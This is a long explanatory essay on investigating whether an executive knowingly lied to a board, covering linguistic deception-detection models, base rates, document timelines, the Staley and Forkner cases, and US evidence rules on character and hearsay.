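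When given a deceptive call and a truthful call picked at random, the model scored the deceptive one higher 57% to 63% of the time for chief executives and 58% to 67% of the time for finance chiefs, depending on the definition of deception, compared with 50% for random guessing. It did at least as well as the models based on accounting figures that researchers normally use to look for manipulated earnings.

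It works much less well as a way to accuse anyone. Under the strictest definition, about 75 of the 1,600 or so finance chiefs' calls in the highest-scoring tenth were deceptive, or 4.7%, compared with 1.7% of all finance chiefs' calls. The other 200 deceptive calls scored lower. The chief executives' model, used in the same way, classified 89% of calls correctly, whereas labeling every call honest would have been correct 98.4% of the time.

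The word lists explain some of this. The model counts words regardless of context, and its list of extremely positive words includes anything beginning with "secur". The invented chief executive's message from 3 March, "The security audit will be finished before launch," would score a point for extreme positive emotion, which under the stricter definitions was one of the strongest signs of deception in chief executives. "Awful", "tremendous" and "unbelievable" appear on both the extremely positive and the extremely negative lists. Such oddities may partly cancel out over the 3,000 words a chief executive speaks on an average call, but not in an eight-word message.

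Any verbal signs of deception also differed between chief executives and finance chiefs. Deceptive chief executives used more words like "fantastic" and fewer anxious ones, while deceptive finance chiefs used more negations. Both used phrases like "you know" and "everybody knows" more often. Larcker and Zakolyukina found that this was associated with roughly double the odds of deception, but only when a chief executive used 29 more such phrases in a call of typical length. The average chief executive used fewer than six.

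The more basic weakness is in the labels, because a restatement shows that the accounts were wrong but not that the person on the call knew. Larcker and Zakolyukina acknowledge assuming that the executives either manipulated the accounts or knew investors were getting false figures. That must sometimes be untrue. Around 2005 hundreds of companies discovered that they had been accounting for leases incorrectly, and it would be strange if all their chief executives had known. Three of the four definitions try to exclude honest mistakes, but they rely on press releases, lawsuits and investigations, which reflect who got into trouble as well as who lied.

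The labels can also be wrong the other way, because an executive whose fraud nobody discovered counts as truthful. The share of chief executives' calls labelled deceptive under the loosest definition fell from 20% in 2003 to 4% in 2007, in part because the later frauds had had less time to surface. Each label also covers a whole call, including the many true things the executive said on it. The researchers split the calls at random into training and test data, so one executive's calls could appear in both. Some of the model's success may therefore come from recognising how particular people, or people at troubled companies, talk.

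A dossier's compiler makes the same assumption whenever they label a statement a lie because events later proved it false.

Emails pose a further problem because usually nobody has labelled them as honest or deceptive. After the energy company Enron collapsed, regulators released a very large collection of its staff's messages. In 2005 the computer scientists P. S. Keila and David Skillicorn ranked these emails by how well they matched a profile of deceptive writing: few first-person pronouns, few words like "except", and many negative words and verbs of action. Deceptive emails appeared near the top, along with others that reflected a badly run company. But without an independent list of which Enron emails were lies, nobody can say what share of the lies the method found or how many honest people's emails it ranked highly. Hauch excluded the study from the meta-analysis because it calculated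 its language patterns in an unsuitable way.

If people lie in different ways, a model of one person might work better than a model of everybody. Sophie van der Zee and colleagues built one for Donald Trump, using several hundred tweets from his first term as president that journalists had fact-checked. It classified about 74% of new tweets correctly, some five percentage points better than general-purpose models. They argued that because his incorrect tweets differed in language from his correct ones, the errors were not random mistakes. But honest errors could also differ in language, because people may make them more often on some subjects than others, and word choice varies by subject. Fact-checking also shows only whether a tweet was accurate, not whether its author believed it.

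The method is of limited use to a board. To build a model of its chief executive, the board would first need several hundred of her statements that someone had already checked against the facts. If it had those, it would learn more by reading the false ones than from the model.

### Language models as judges

Unlike word-counting programs, large language models take account of context and meaning, so they could in principle notice that an answer avoids the question. In 2025 David Markowitz and Levine reported twelve studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, judged whether people were telling the truth. The studies varied in the type and length of the conversation, the medium and the share of lies.

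The model was most accurate with people describing their feelings about friends. It was right 57.7% of the time, about as often as a human judge, and it judged most of the statements to be true. When an interviewer had questioned people about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. In interviews where human judges are right more than 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the researchers used a realistic proportion of lies. The setting seems to have influenced its judgments more than the individual answers did, and a board's inquiry is a setting that suggests guilt.

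Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model from 2024, and the much more capable models available now may well do better on the same tests. However, neither a person nor a better model could determine from its wording alone whether the 3 March message was a lie.

### How lies usually come to light

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by listening carefully. In 2002 Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked 202 students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. Most had learned from someone else, from physical evidence or from a confession, often days, weeks or months later. Hardly any had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. The students could describe only lies they had discovered, so the study can't show how many went unnoticed, but it suggests looking for those in the same kinds of sources. McDonald's similarly came to doubt Easterbrook's denial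 because of a tip and the records on its own server.

Context also helps people judge a statement when they first hear it. In experiments that J. Pete Blair, Levine and a colleague published in 2010, judges who knew relevant facts about the situation were right 75% of the time on average, compared with 57% for judges who didn't. That 18-point gain is far larger than any produced by familiarity, sound or a view of the speaker's face in the experiments that Bond and DePaulo pooled. For the audit, the relevant facts would be the date of the auditors' cancellation and who had received it. Checking a statement against what its author knew is slower than running software over it, but more likely to give the right answer.

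### Deciding what to read first

A tool that is only slightly better than chance can still be worth running if nobody treats its output as findings. Suppose an inquiry has 10,000 of the chief executive's messages, 2% of them deceptive, and a tool that correctly classifies 70% of lies and 70% of truths. That accuracy is generous given the evidence above.

| | Deceptive | Truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
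| Flagged | 140 | 2,940 | 3,080 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 6,860 | 6,920 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 140 of the 3,080 flagged messages are deceptive, or 4.5%, but a director who hears that a tool with 70% accuracy has flagged a message will probably think there is a 70% chance that it is a lie. The tool classifies most honest messages correctly, but there are 49 of them for every deceptive one. For more than half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 70% of the lies, the tool would have to flag fewer than 1.5% of the honest messages instead of 30%.

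Even if a second tool's errors were completely independent of the first's, only about 10% of the messages that both flagged would be deceptive. The real figure would be lower, because two programs that count similar words will make many of the same errors.

The flags can still help decide which messages to check first. Reading alone won't reveal which messages are lies, so someone has to check each one against other records. If each check takes twenty minutes, finding a lie takes about seven hours in the flagged pile and nearly seventeen hours among messages taken at random. That difference matters when the deadline is short, but stopping after the flagged pile would miss the 60 deceptive messages in the unflagged pile.

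The 2% is invented, and in a real inquiry nobody knows the figure at the start. If only 0.2% of the messages were deceptive, fewer than one flag in 200 would be right. But investigators can raise the base rate by choosing where to look. If they took only messages to directors about the audit, from the fortnight before launch, and one in five of those was deceptive, the same tool's flags would be right about 37% of the time. Choosing the subject, recipients and dates would raise the share of lies tenfold, whereas the tool only doubles it. In a set that small, the investigators should probably just check every message.

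Flags from a word-counting tool also shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence. An executive who habitually writes "fantastic" will trigger the tool repeatedly whether or not she is honest, so fifty flags on her messages may reflect one habit of speech. Comparing her with a colleague who writes more drily would be even worse. The tool's repeated errors about one person's style can't help show how consistently people lie.

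If the committee uses such a tool, the people reading the messages shouldn't see the scores. A reader who knows that software has flagged an ambiguous message is likely to read it less charitably, and this kind of circular reasoning spoils many dossiers. Investigators can mix flagged and unflagged messages in the same queue, which also lets them check whether the flags are accurate at this company.

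A language model is probably more useful for finding conflicts between documents than for judging honesty. Investigators can ask it to list every statement the chief executive made about the audit, with dates and recipients, and to pair each with any message suggesting that she had been told something different. It will miss some conflicts and report some that don't exist, but each result is a pair of documents that a person can compare, and a false match takes only a few minutes to discard. A deception score of 0.83 includes no evidence that the chief executive could answer or the committee could check.

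## Proving that one statement was knowingly false

When two documents conflict, somebody was wrong but may not have lied. Investigators still have to work out what the speaker knew when she spoke, mostly by putting the records in order of date and time, then trying hard to find an honest explanation for them.

### Building a statement-and-knowledge table

Investigators should first establish exactly what was said and who heard it. Minutes are a weak source for the wording because the secretary usually summarises. "The chief executive confirmed that the audit was on schedule" could summarise a firm promise or a vague reassurance. A recording, a slide or a director's own notes may preserve the real words. A second-hand report, like several in the memo about Sam Altman, is only a lead until someone who heard the words confirms them.

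The investigators then need to find out how things stood on that date, without relying on the speaker's account. For a statement made on 3 March, they need to know whether the plan on that day was for an audit to finish before launch. Knowing that no audit had happened by 1 April isn't enough.

Her knowledge is harder to establish. An email in her inbox shows only that it was delivered. A log may show that it was opened from her account, but an assistant could have opened it, or she could have clicked past it while looking for something else. A reply that deals with the contents is much stronger evidence, and an action she took because of the message is stronger still.

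For each damaging record, investigators should write down the honest explanations they can think of and the documents each would have left. They should search for those documents as hard as they searched for the damaging ones, and start before the interview, because an honest executive can forget the fact that clears her. In the interview, they should show her the records and write down her reply.

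The table below does this for the invented audit. The company launched its product on 1 April without an audit. All times are in San Francisco time.

| Date and time | Record | What it shows | Innocent explanation | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 4:20 p.m. | Finance manager's email proposing to cancel the outside audit | The proposal reached her account, which opened it at 4:41 | Her assistant opened it | The assistant had no access to the account |
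| 2 March, 5:00 p.m. | Her email cancelling the audit | She knew the auditors weren't coming | Someone else sent it | It came from her phone, and she agrees she wrote it |
| 3 March, 10:00 a.m. | Recording of the board meeting: "The security audit will be finished before launch" | Her exact words to five directors | She meant a check by her own staff | The security team had planned none |
| 3 March, 2:30 p.m. | Auditors' notice confirming the cancellation | The auditors had accepted it | She didn't know this when she spoke | True, but she had asked for it herself |
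| 9 March, 11:15 a.m. | Second audit firm's email declining the work | She had looked for a replacement | She still expected to find one | She contacted no third firm |

The first four rows look conclusive, and someone compiling a hostile dossier would probably stop there. The investigators found the fifth only because of her reply, in which she said she had cancelled the auditors because they were expensive and had asked another firm to take over. A search for "audit" had missed that request, sent at 6:10 p.m. on 2 March, because she had called the job "the pen test" (short for penetration test, a simulated attack on a system).

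Her reply changes the accusation but doesn't refute it. On 3 March she knew that the audit the directors had in mind had been cancelled, and she only hoped for a replacement. That makes her assurance misleading and perhaps reckless, but not a plain lie. From 9 March, however, she knew that nobody was going to do the work. If she told no director before the launch, her silence over those three weeks is stronger evidence of deception than her assurance.

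An explanation can also fail because documents that should exist if it were true are missing, but the strength of that evidence depends on the search. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a message about the approach would survive if she had approached another firm. If investigators could find every surviving message and none mentioned the approach, the odds that she was telling the truth would fall to a tenth of what they were. If their search finds only 61% of relevant messages, as in the sampling example earlier, and turns up none, the odds fall only to about 45% of their earlier value.

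The interview should start with an open question, such as what she understood about the audit on 3 March, before she sees the records, so that she can't fit her account to them. She should then see the records in full threads and have several days to answer in writing. Her answers should appear in her own words beside the rows they concern, including "I don't remember". British public inquiries give people they intend to criticise a similar chance to respond, a practice known as Maxwellisation.

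### Why English commercial judges start with documents

Courts have long preferred records to recollection. In 1985 the appeal judge Robert Goff advised courts in fraud cases to test witnesses against facts proved independently of them, especially by documents, and to consider their motives and the overall probabilities. Mr Justice Leggatt went further in *Gestmin SGPS Sa v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd and Another* (2013), in which a Portuguese company sued its bank over an investment that lost money.

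*Evidence based on recollection* reproduces a passage in which Leggatt argued that the legal system had not absorbed "the lessons of a century of psychological research" on memory. People suppose that vivid memories and confident witnesses are probably accurate. Litigation makes this worse, because a witness's statement goes through several drafts, and months later the witness rereads it with the documents before giving evidence. By then, Leggatt said, the witness may be remembering the statement more than the events. He concluded that in a commercial case a judge should rely little, if at all, on witnesses' recollections of meetings and conversations, and should infer what happened from documents and known or probable facts. He still thought cross-examination was useful, mainly for testing the documents and the witness's motives.

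Critics replied that people who write documents have motives too. An executive who expects a dispute can write a flattering memo to file, and a careful one can write nothing. The rule also favours whichever side produces more documents. The Court of Appeal took up some of these concerns in *Kogan v Martin* (2019), a dispute between former partners over who had written the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins*. The trial judge had treated Leggatt's remarks as a warning against relying on witnesses' recollections at all. The appeal judges called this a serious error, because *Gestmin* lays down no general rule and a court must make findings on all the evidence. They also pointed out that two people who lived together were unlikely to have documented every conversation about a script. They ordered a new trial, and Julia Kogan, whose evidence the first judge had discounted, won recognition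 as a joint author.

The business courts have since tried to protect memory rather than ignore it. For statements signed from April 2021 onward, they require witnesses to list the documents they looked at in preparation. An inquiry can require the same, and can also work out which of the events it is examining would normally have left a record. A cancelled contract would have, but a reassurance in a corridor would not, so the recollections of the people present may be the best evidence of it.

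### When knowing becomes dishonesty

The English test of dishonesty comes from the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, won about £7.7 million at a London casino by recognising tiny differences in the patterns on the backs of cards and persuading the dealer to turn the valuable ones round. The casino refused to pay, and he sued and lost, although he sincerely believed his method was legitimate.

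Under the test, the court first decides what the person actually knew or believed about the facts. The belief doesn't have to be reasonable, although it is harder to accept that someone held a very unreasonable one. The court then decides whether ordinary decent people would consider the conduct dishonest given that knowledge or belief, even if the person disagrees. Criminal courts had previously required proof that defendants realised ordinary people would think them dishonest, which helped those with the lowest standards. The Supreme Court didn't need to settle this, because it held that cheating at gambling doesn't require dishonesty, but the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2020 that criminal courts should follow the new test.

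An executive therefore cannot defend a knowingly false statement by saying she believed directors were better off not hearing bad news. A genuine mistake about the facts, however, is a complete defense. In practice, most disputes are about what the executive knew, which is why the table matters.

### Jes Staley's letter

The case against Jes Staley depended on two statements in a letter he did not write. US authorities arrested the financier Jeffrey Epstein on sex-trafficking charges in July 2019, and in August the FCA asked Barclays how it had satisfied itself about Staley's relationship with Epstein. On 8 October Nigel Higgins, the bank's chairman, replied that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". The FCA did not allege that Staley had known of Epstein's crimes or taken part in them.

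The Upper Tribunal first considered whether the two statements were accurate, leaving aside what Staley believed. JPMorgan, his former employer, had given the FCA more than 1,200 emails between Staley and Epstein. Besides the declarations of friendship, the emails showed Staley consulting Epstein about his pay, confidential deals and his move to Barclays. They were still emailing on 25 October 2015, and Staley said they last spoke by phone on about 29 October, the day after Barclays announced his appointment. He started work on 1 December. The tribunal held that both statements were inaccurate.

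The tribunal then considered what Staley knew, and relied partly on an older email. In October 2015, when a newspaper was asking about his relationship with Epstein, Staley told Epstein that he would keep things simple and say "I've known you as a client". The tribunal saw this as the start of a strategy of playing down the relationship. Four years later Bob Hoyt, the bank's general counsel, sent Staley the draft letter and asked whether its language was "fair and accurate". They spoke for about five minutes the next day, and Hoyt reported to Higgins that Staley was comfortable with it.

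Staley offered several innocent explanations that documents could test. One was that he wrote warmly to everybody. Higgins supported this, saying Staley sent "extraordinarily affectionate emails to lots of people". The judges therefore read examples of his emails to others. He had called one person a "soul mate", but such phrases usually came at the end of business messages, and none of the emails were as warm as those he sent Epstein. His lawyers also objected that nobody could compare his correspondence with Epstein to Epstein's correspondence with other powerful people. The tribunal rightly considered this irrelevant, since Epstein could have had other close friends too.

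Staley also argued that "contact" meant meeting in person. He had last met Epstein in April 2015, and the tribunal accepted that this could be described as well before he joined the bank. Hoyt had been thinking of meetings when he drafted the letter. But the tribunal found no evidence that Hoyt had told Staley to read the word that way, and Staley conceded under cross-examination that "contact" covered emails and calls.

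Staley's best argument was that he understood the FCA to be asking only whether he had known about Epstein's crimes. The FCA had made this argument easier by asking its question in a phone call of less than seven minutes and keeping an inadequate note of it. The tribunal found that in a second call, on 4 October 2019, an FCA official had asked Barclays to add the words about there being no close relationship to the letter. Nobody made a note of that call. Staley's lawyers argued that if he had wanted to exploit wording that others had given him, he would hardly have queried it with the general counsel first.

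The tribunal answered that Hoyt and Higgins had accepted the wording because of what Staley had told them, and that he alone knew the facts. Even on his narrow reading of the question, the letter would still have described a close relationship as not close. This seems decisive, because misunderstanding why someone asked about the relationship wouldn't change how close it was.

Because the notes were missing, the judges had to choose between recollections, much as *Kogan* allows. They preferred Hoyt's account of the October call, although he had not been on it, because Higgins had described it to him immediately afterwards. Another witness, Staley's former chief of staff, was sure that she had not deleted a sentence describing the two men as "professionally fairly close" from an early draft, because the deletion looked black in the copy she saw and she used blue ink. Hoyt then produced the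 original, in which the ink was blue, and she accepted that she must have deleted the sentence. The tribunal didn't think she had tried to mislead anyone.

Staley also complained that the FCA had shown him only 15 of the emails at his first interview. The judges accepted that interview answers should carry less weight if the investigators treated the person unfairly. But they found the selection reasonable, because he didn't need to see 1,200 emails to remember whether a friendship was close, and they relied little on the interviews in any case. A board should probably disclose more, because its chief executive may need the whole file to find the email that supports her.

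The tribunal inferred that Staley, knowing the facts, must have seen the risk of misleading the FCA, and had therefore acted recklessly and without integrity. It added that such recklessness "does not involve dishonesty". According to Kat Country 98.9, Staley said he was disappointed but welcomed the tribunal's acceptance that he was not dishonest. However, the FCA had alleged recklessness, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether ordinary decent people would call his conduct dishonest. Someone citing the case should say the tribunal found that he recklessly misled a regulator.

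The tribunal left Staley's ban in place but cut the fine from £1.8 million to about £1.1 million, because Barclays had since cancelled deferred shares that the FCA had counted as income. His time to seek permission to appeal ran out on 10 July 2025, and the FCA issued its final notice on 23 July. The FCA later proposed changing its rules so that it could impose higher fines on individuals (Umesh, 2026, *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals*). In another case, a judge cited the tribunal's remarks about candour against a firm whose director had repeatedly told the regulator something untrue (Solicitors Journal, *Tribunal refuses £1.1m costs claim against FCA in BriceAmery Capital case*).

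### Mark Forkner's message

None of the emails against Staley contained a confession. The best-known message against Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 Max, seemed to contain one, but a jury acquitted him. Forkner was not an executive, but his case is a warning against relying on damning quotations. In November 2016 he told a colleague in a chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". (Courthouse News dates the message to 2017, but the indictment puts his discovery in November 2016.) He was referring to what he had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Investigators later linked MCAS to two crashes that killed 346 people.

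A lie is normally a knowing falsehood, so the message seems to clear Forkner of having lied up to that point. It may prove that he had just learned his earlier description was wrong. Prosecutors therefore needed to show what he did afterwards. They said he had found out in 2016 that the software had changed and failed to tell the FAA team that decided how much training pilots would need. The team learned of the problem only after the first crash, in 2018. Stacey Klein, an FAA official, testified that Forkner told her MCAS would activate only in high-speed situations that airline pilots would never encounter, the Star-Telegram reported. The indictment also relied on a January 2017 email in which he asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying it operated far outside normal flying conditions.

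Prosecutors alleged a financial motive, claiming that the test pilot's conduct helped Boeing avoid tens of millions of dollars in penalties it would have owed airlines if pilots had needed more training (Koenig, 2022, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*).

Forkner's lawyers said the message was a complaint about a flight simulator, not about MCAS. On that reading, he had learned nothing about the real plane. AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* reports that the defence also called him a scapegoat for Boeing and the FAA, and maintained that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes. His colleague's reply in the chat, that it hadn't been a lie because nobody had told them, gives this last claim some support. But Forkner had just written in the same thread that MCAS was now active at low speed. This helps the prosecution, because he could have been complaining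 about the simulator and still have noticed a change in the software it was simulating.

The Department of Justice had charged Forkner with six counts of fraud, two of which were dismissed the month before the verdict, FlightGlobal reported. The trial on the remaining four ended on 23 March 2022. Forkner did not testify, and his lawyers called one witness, a Boeing pilot who spoke for about an hour. The jury took less than two hours to find him not guilty on every count.

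Jurors give no reasons, so nobody knows whether they believed the simulator explanation, thought Forkner did not intend to defraud anyone or simply found the case unproved. The verdict means that the prosecution did not prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution, as Shepardson reported, and admitted in the agreement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. That admission doesn't settle Forkner's case either, because he was not a party to the agreement and a company facing prosecution has its own reasons for accepting an account that blames two employees.

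The chat would be one row in a statement-and-knowledge table. The most informative other rows would be any engineering notice sent to Forkner about the change, the simulator's fault log, and every later message in which he described MCAS to the FAA. If an inquiry has the quotation but none of these, it should record that he may have learned something in November 2016 and keep looking.

### Common misreadings

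People exaggerate and joke in private messages, and a transcript doesn't record their tone. Leggatt considered a spoken example in *Blue v Ashley* (2017). Jeffrey Blue, a consultant, said that during an evening in a pub Mike Ashley, the owner of the retailer Sports Direct, had promised him £15 million if the company's share price doubled to £8, which it later did. Leggatt accepted that Ashley had said something of the kind, but held that nobody present would have taken it seriously. Investigators who suspect sarcasm should look at how the recipient responded. Suppose the chief executive writes "Sure, let's just lie to the board" to the head of security. If the head of security answers with a laughing emoji and sends the directors the true figures, the message was a joke, but if he sends them false figures, it probably wasn't.

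A thread can be incomplete even when nobody has cropped a screenshot, because the participants may have moved to another app or started talking instead. In July 2015, while Staley was discussing the Barclays job with Epstein by email, Epstein advised him to use only the phone. From then on, a gap in the emails was poor evidence that they had stopped discussing the job, and the tribunal concluded that they had probably gone on to discuss it by phone. Phone records can at least show that a call took place and how long it lasted.

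Hindsight is hard to correct because readers don't notice it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that outcome as more predictable than the others did, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Directors who know that the product launched unaudited will tend to see every earlier delay as an obvious warning. One remedy is to give an outsider only the records that the chief executive had by 3 March and ask how likely the audit looked at that point. If the outsider says 80%, a confident forecast was at most overstated.

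A change of plan is easily mistaken for a lie because the record contains both the promise and its breach. English law has treated a false statement of intention as a possible fraud since at least *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). Directors had borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to improve and expand the business, when they wanted it to pay pressing debts. They were liable because they misstated their purpose when they borrowed it. If they had meant what they said and later diverted the money to pay an unexpected bill, the original statement would have been true.

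Evidence of a sincere plan is often routine, such as a purchase order, a room booking or a request for staff to keep a week free. If investigators find such records from before 3 March and a cancellation on the 15th, they should add a row for the 15th to the table and find out what she told the directors after that date.

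## Using several incidents together: the rules in court

A statement-and-knowledge table covers one statement, but a dossier may contain thirty incidents that its compiler wants readers to judge together. Courts allow this only for some purposes. A board doesn't have to follow the courts' rules, but judges developed them because jurors misuse this sort of evidence, and directors can make the same mistakes.

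Suppose the company sues its former chief executive for misleading the directors about the security audit. Its lawyers have found two other incidents. The previous September, she told the directors that an outside firm was testing the payment system, although she had cancelled that test in August. Ten years earlier, at another company, she had inflated her travel expenses.

### Why courts distrust arguments from character

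Rule 404(a) in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) bars lawyers in US federal courts from using evidence of a person's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. A company therefore can't argue that an executive who cheated on her expenses is dishonest and so probably lied about an audit.

Courts accept that such arguments have some value as evidence. The official notes in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) quote a 1948 Supreme Court opinion that excludes character evidence "despite its admitted probative value", because of the confusion, surprise and prejudice it causes. Jurors who hear about the expenses may decide that she deserves to lose, regardless of what happened in March. They may also spend a day of the trial on hotel bills, while she looks for witnesses to events from ten years ago.

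In a civil case, the same rule stops her from calling friends to testify that she is honest and so wouldn't have misled the board. A criminal defendant may call such witnesses, because their liberty is at stake and the state has far greater resources. The prosecution may then reply with evidence of bad character.

### Other incidents as proof of knowledge or intent

The company has a better chance of using the September incident. Rule 404(b) allows evidence of other acts for purposes that don't depend on character, such as proving motive, intent, a plan, knowledge or the absence of a mistake. Suppose the chief executive says she assumed that the head of security would tell the directors about the cancelled audit. In September, a director emailed her to complain that nobody had told him about the cancelled payment test, and she apologised and promised to report such things herself. A juror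 can conclude from this that by March she knew the directors expected to hear from her, without forming any opinion of her character.

A plan can also connect incidents. If an executive wrote a list in January of bad news to withhold until a funding round closed, and an audit was on it, the other items help explain her silence about the audit.

An incident's value also depends on what the two sides dispute. If she denied only that she spoke the words on the 3 March recording, the September exchange would add little except a suggestion that she is the sort of person who would say them.

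Lawyers can usually think of a permitted purpose. *Character Assassination*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, notes that courts admit evidence of other misconduct under Rule 404(b) every day, and that the rule has produced more published opinions than any other part of the evidence rules. Since December 2020, federal prosecutors have had to give the defence written notice of the purpose and of the reasoning that connects the evidence to it. Civil lawyers don't have to do this, but doing so would improve most dossiers. For each incident, the compiler should write down what the incident proves and how, without relying on "because she is dishonest" at any step.

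Courts don't require much proof that the other incident happened. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), unrelated to the 1983 securities case of the same name. Huddleston had offered stolen videotapes for $3 or less when they had cost $4.53 each to make. He said he hadn't known they were stolen. To show that he had known, prosecutors called a shopkeeper who had bought 38 new televisions from him at $28 each, and an undercover FBI agent to whom he had offered about $20,000 worth of appliances for $8,000. All the goods came from the same supplier. The appliances were certainly stolen, but there was no direct proof that the televisions were.

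The justices unanimously held that a trial judge doesn't have to be persuaded that the other act took place, only that a jury could reasonably find it more likely than not. The price and quantity of the televisions, the missing bill of sale and the stolen goods from the same supplier were enough to meet that standard. Relying on the stolen tapes wasn't circular, because everyone agreed that they were stolen and disputed only whether Huddleston knew. The Court added that prosecutors may not present a jury with a series of acts supported only by "unsubstantiated innuendo". Some states think this standard gives defendants too little protection and require clear and convincing proof.

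Rule 403 also lets judges exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. Weak proof that the other act happened counts against admitting evidence of it. A judge may exclude a fifteenth incident simply because it proves the same thing as the first fourteen.

In court, the judge decides whether the jury may hear about an incident, and the jury decides whether it happened. Directors do both jobs, so they can easily mistake an incident worth considering for one they have found to be true. The *Huddleston* test is useful for excluding rumours, but an incident that passes it must still meet the standard of proof the board has adopted.

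### Habits and witnesses

A person's habits are admissible under Rule 406 to prove what they did on a particular occasion. The official notes define a habit as a regular response to a repeated, specific situation, such as signalling by hand before every left turn, whereas character is a general tendency such as honesty. Lying to directors is almost never a habit in this sense, because the lies and the occasions vary, but routine office behaviour often is. If the chief executive had forwarded each of the auditors' previous twenty letters to the directors within a day, her failure to forward the cancellation would be hard to explain as forgetfulness.

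If she testifies, Rule 608(b) lets the judge allow the other side's lawyer to ask about specific past conduct that bears on her truthfulness, so the expenses could come up after all. If she denies inflating them, the lawyer generally can't produce the old receipts just to show that she is untruthful. Courts permit this propensity reasoning, from past dishonesty to present dishonesty, only to help jurors decide whether to believe her testimony. The chief executive's lawyers can ask the dossier's compiler the same kind of question.

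A board that interviews both of them can reasonably make the same distinction. Proof that she padded her expenses ten years ago is a reason to check her interview answers against documents, but it is very weak evidence about what she knew on 3 March.

### Repeated mistakes in one direction

In 1915 an English jury tried George Joseph Smith for murdering Bessie Mundy, who had drowned in her bath in 1912, two years after going through a marriage ceremony with him. He said it was an accident. The prosecution showed that two other women had since drowned in their baths, both within weeks of marrying him, and that he had gained financially from the deaths. Although one such death could be an accident, it was not believable that all three were. The jury convicted him, and the appeal court approved the use of the other deaths as evidence.

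The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore turned this reasoning into a general principle, now known as the doctrine of chances. If an event rarely happens innocently, each repetition makes an innocent explanation less likely. The argument starts from the number of events, so jurors don't need to think badly of the defendant first.

The direction of an executive's errors can help show whether they were deliberate. Suppose the chief executive gave the directors twelve wrong figures in two years, and all twelve made the company look better than it was. Someone who was only careless should sometimes err the other way. How improbable the run is depends on the numbers, including how often honest chief executives make such errors, and on whether anyone looked for wrong figures that made the company look worse.

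But the argument rules out only random error. An honest cause that acts constantly will also produce errors in one direction. She may be an optimist, or the sales team may have sent her inflated forecasts every quarter, in which case the twelve errors are one error repeated. Investigators should trace each wrong figure to its source before counting it. They should also look for the date when someone first corrected her. If the finance manager told her after the fourth error that the forecasts always ran high, the remaining eight are much harder to excuse.

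Critics such as the law professor Paul Rothstein argue that the doctrine is still propensity reasoning. The improbability of three accidental drownings shows at most that they weren't all accidents. To conclude that Mundy in particular was murdered, the jury has to assume that a man who drowned one wife was more likely to have drowned another, which is an assumption about Smith's character. Defenders, notably Edward Imwinkelried, reply that jurors can compare the rate of accidents with what ordinary people experience without considering his character. The Oregon Supreme Court sided with the critics in 2021 in *State v. Skillicorn*, where a driver said that a crash was accidental.

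The critics seem to be right about the last step of the argument. Twelve suspicious figures may show that several were lies without showing which, and that matters in a trial about one statement. It matters less to a board deciding whether it can rely on what the chief executive says. Directors can act on the conclusion that several of the twelve figures were deliberately false, even if they can't identify which, but they should not then announce that she lied about any particular one.

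### Hearsay in a dossier

An incident that is relevant for a proper purpose must still be proved with admissible evidence. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that its contents are true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. Almost everything in a dossier was written outside court, but much of it is still admissible.

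The executive's own messages are the easiest for the company to get admitted. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's statement is not hearsay when an opponent offers it against them. So the company can use her email cancelling the audit, but she generally can't use her own memo recording that she had told the directors everything. Rule 803(3) may help her, because it allows statements of a person's present intention. If she wrote on 2 March, "I plan to tell the board once I've found a replacement," that message would be evidence of her plan.

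Many documents matter only because the executive read them. The auditors' notice isn't hearsay if the company offers it to show that she had been warned, because it shows this whether or not the warning was accurate. Her assurance to the directors isn't hearsay either, because the company offers it as a false statement. Investigators should note beside each document whether it is meant to prove that its contents are true or to show what she had been told.

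Rule 803(6) makes a hearsay exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have supplied the information at or near the time of the event, the business must regularly keep such records, and the opponent must not have shown that the source is untrustworthy. The auditors' booking system would probably qualify. A single worried email from the head of security might not, since writing a message at work doesn't make it a routine record. The dossier would almost certainly fail. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's report on a crash as an ordinary business record, because its main use was in litigation rather than in running trains. A memo written to persuade directors to dismiss someone has a similar weakness.

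A colleague's account of what somebody else said usually contains more than one layer of hearsay. Suppose the head of security writes, "Finance told me she never meant to have an audit." The chief executive said this to the finance manager, who told the head of security, who wrote it down. Under Rule 805, each layer must be separately admissible under the hearsay rules. The chief executive's words meet that test if the company offers them against her, but the finance manager's report of them may not. Several passages in Sutskever's memo about Altman have this structure. The company can address the problem by having the finance manager testify to what she heard.

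She may deny it by then, perhaps because she still works for the chief executive's friends. Federal courts used to let jurors treat a witness's earlier contradictory statement as proof of what it said only if the witness had made it under oath in a formal proceeding. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) described this exemption as very limited. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removed the requirement of an oath and a formal proceeding, effective 1 December 2026. If the finance manager testifies that the chief executive always wanted an audit, and her old message says the opposite, jurors may now believe the message. This makes messages from colleagues more valuable in court, but only if those colleagues testify and the other side can question them.

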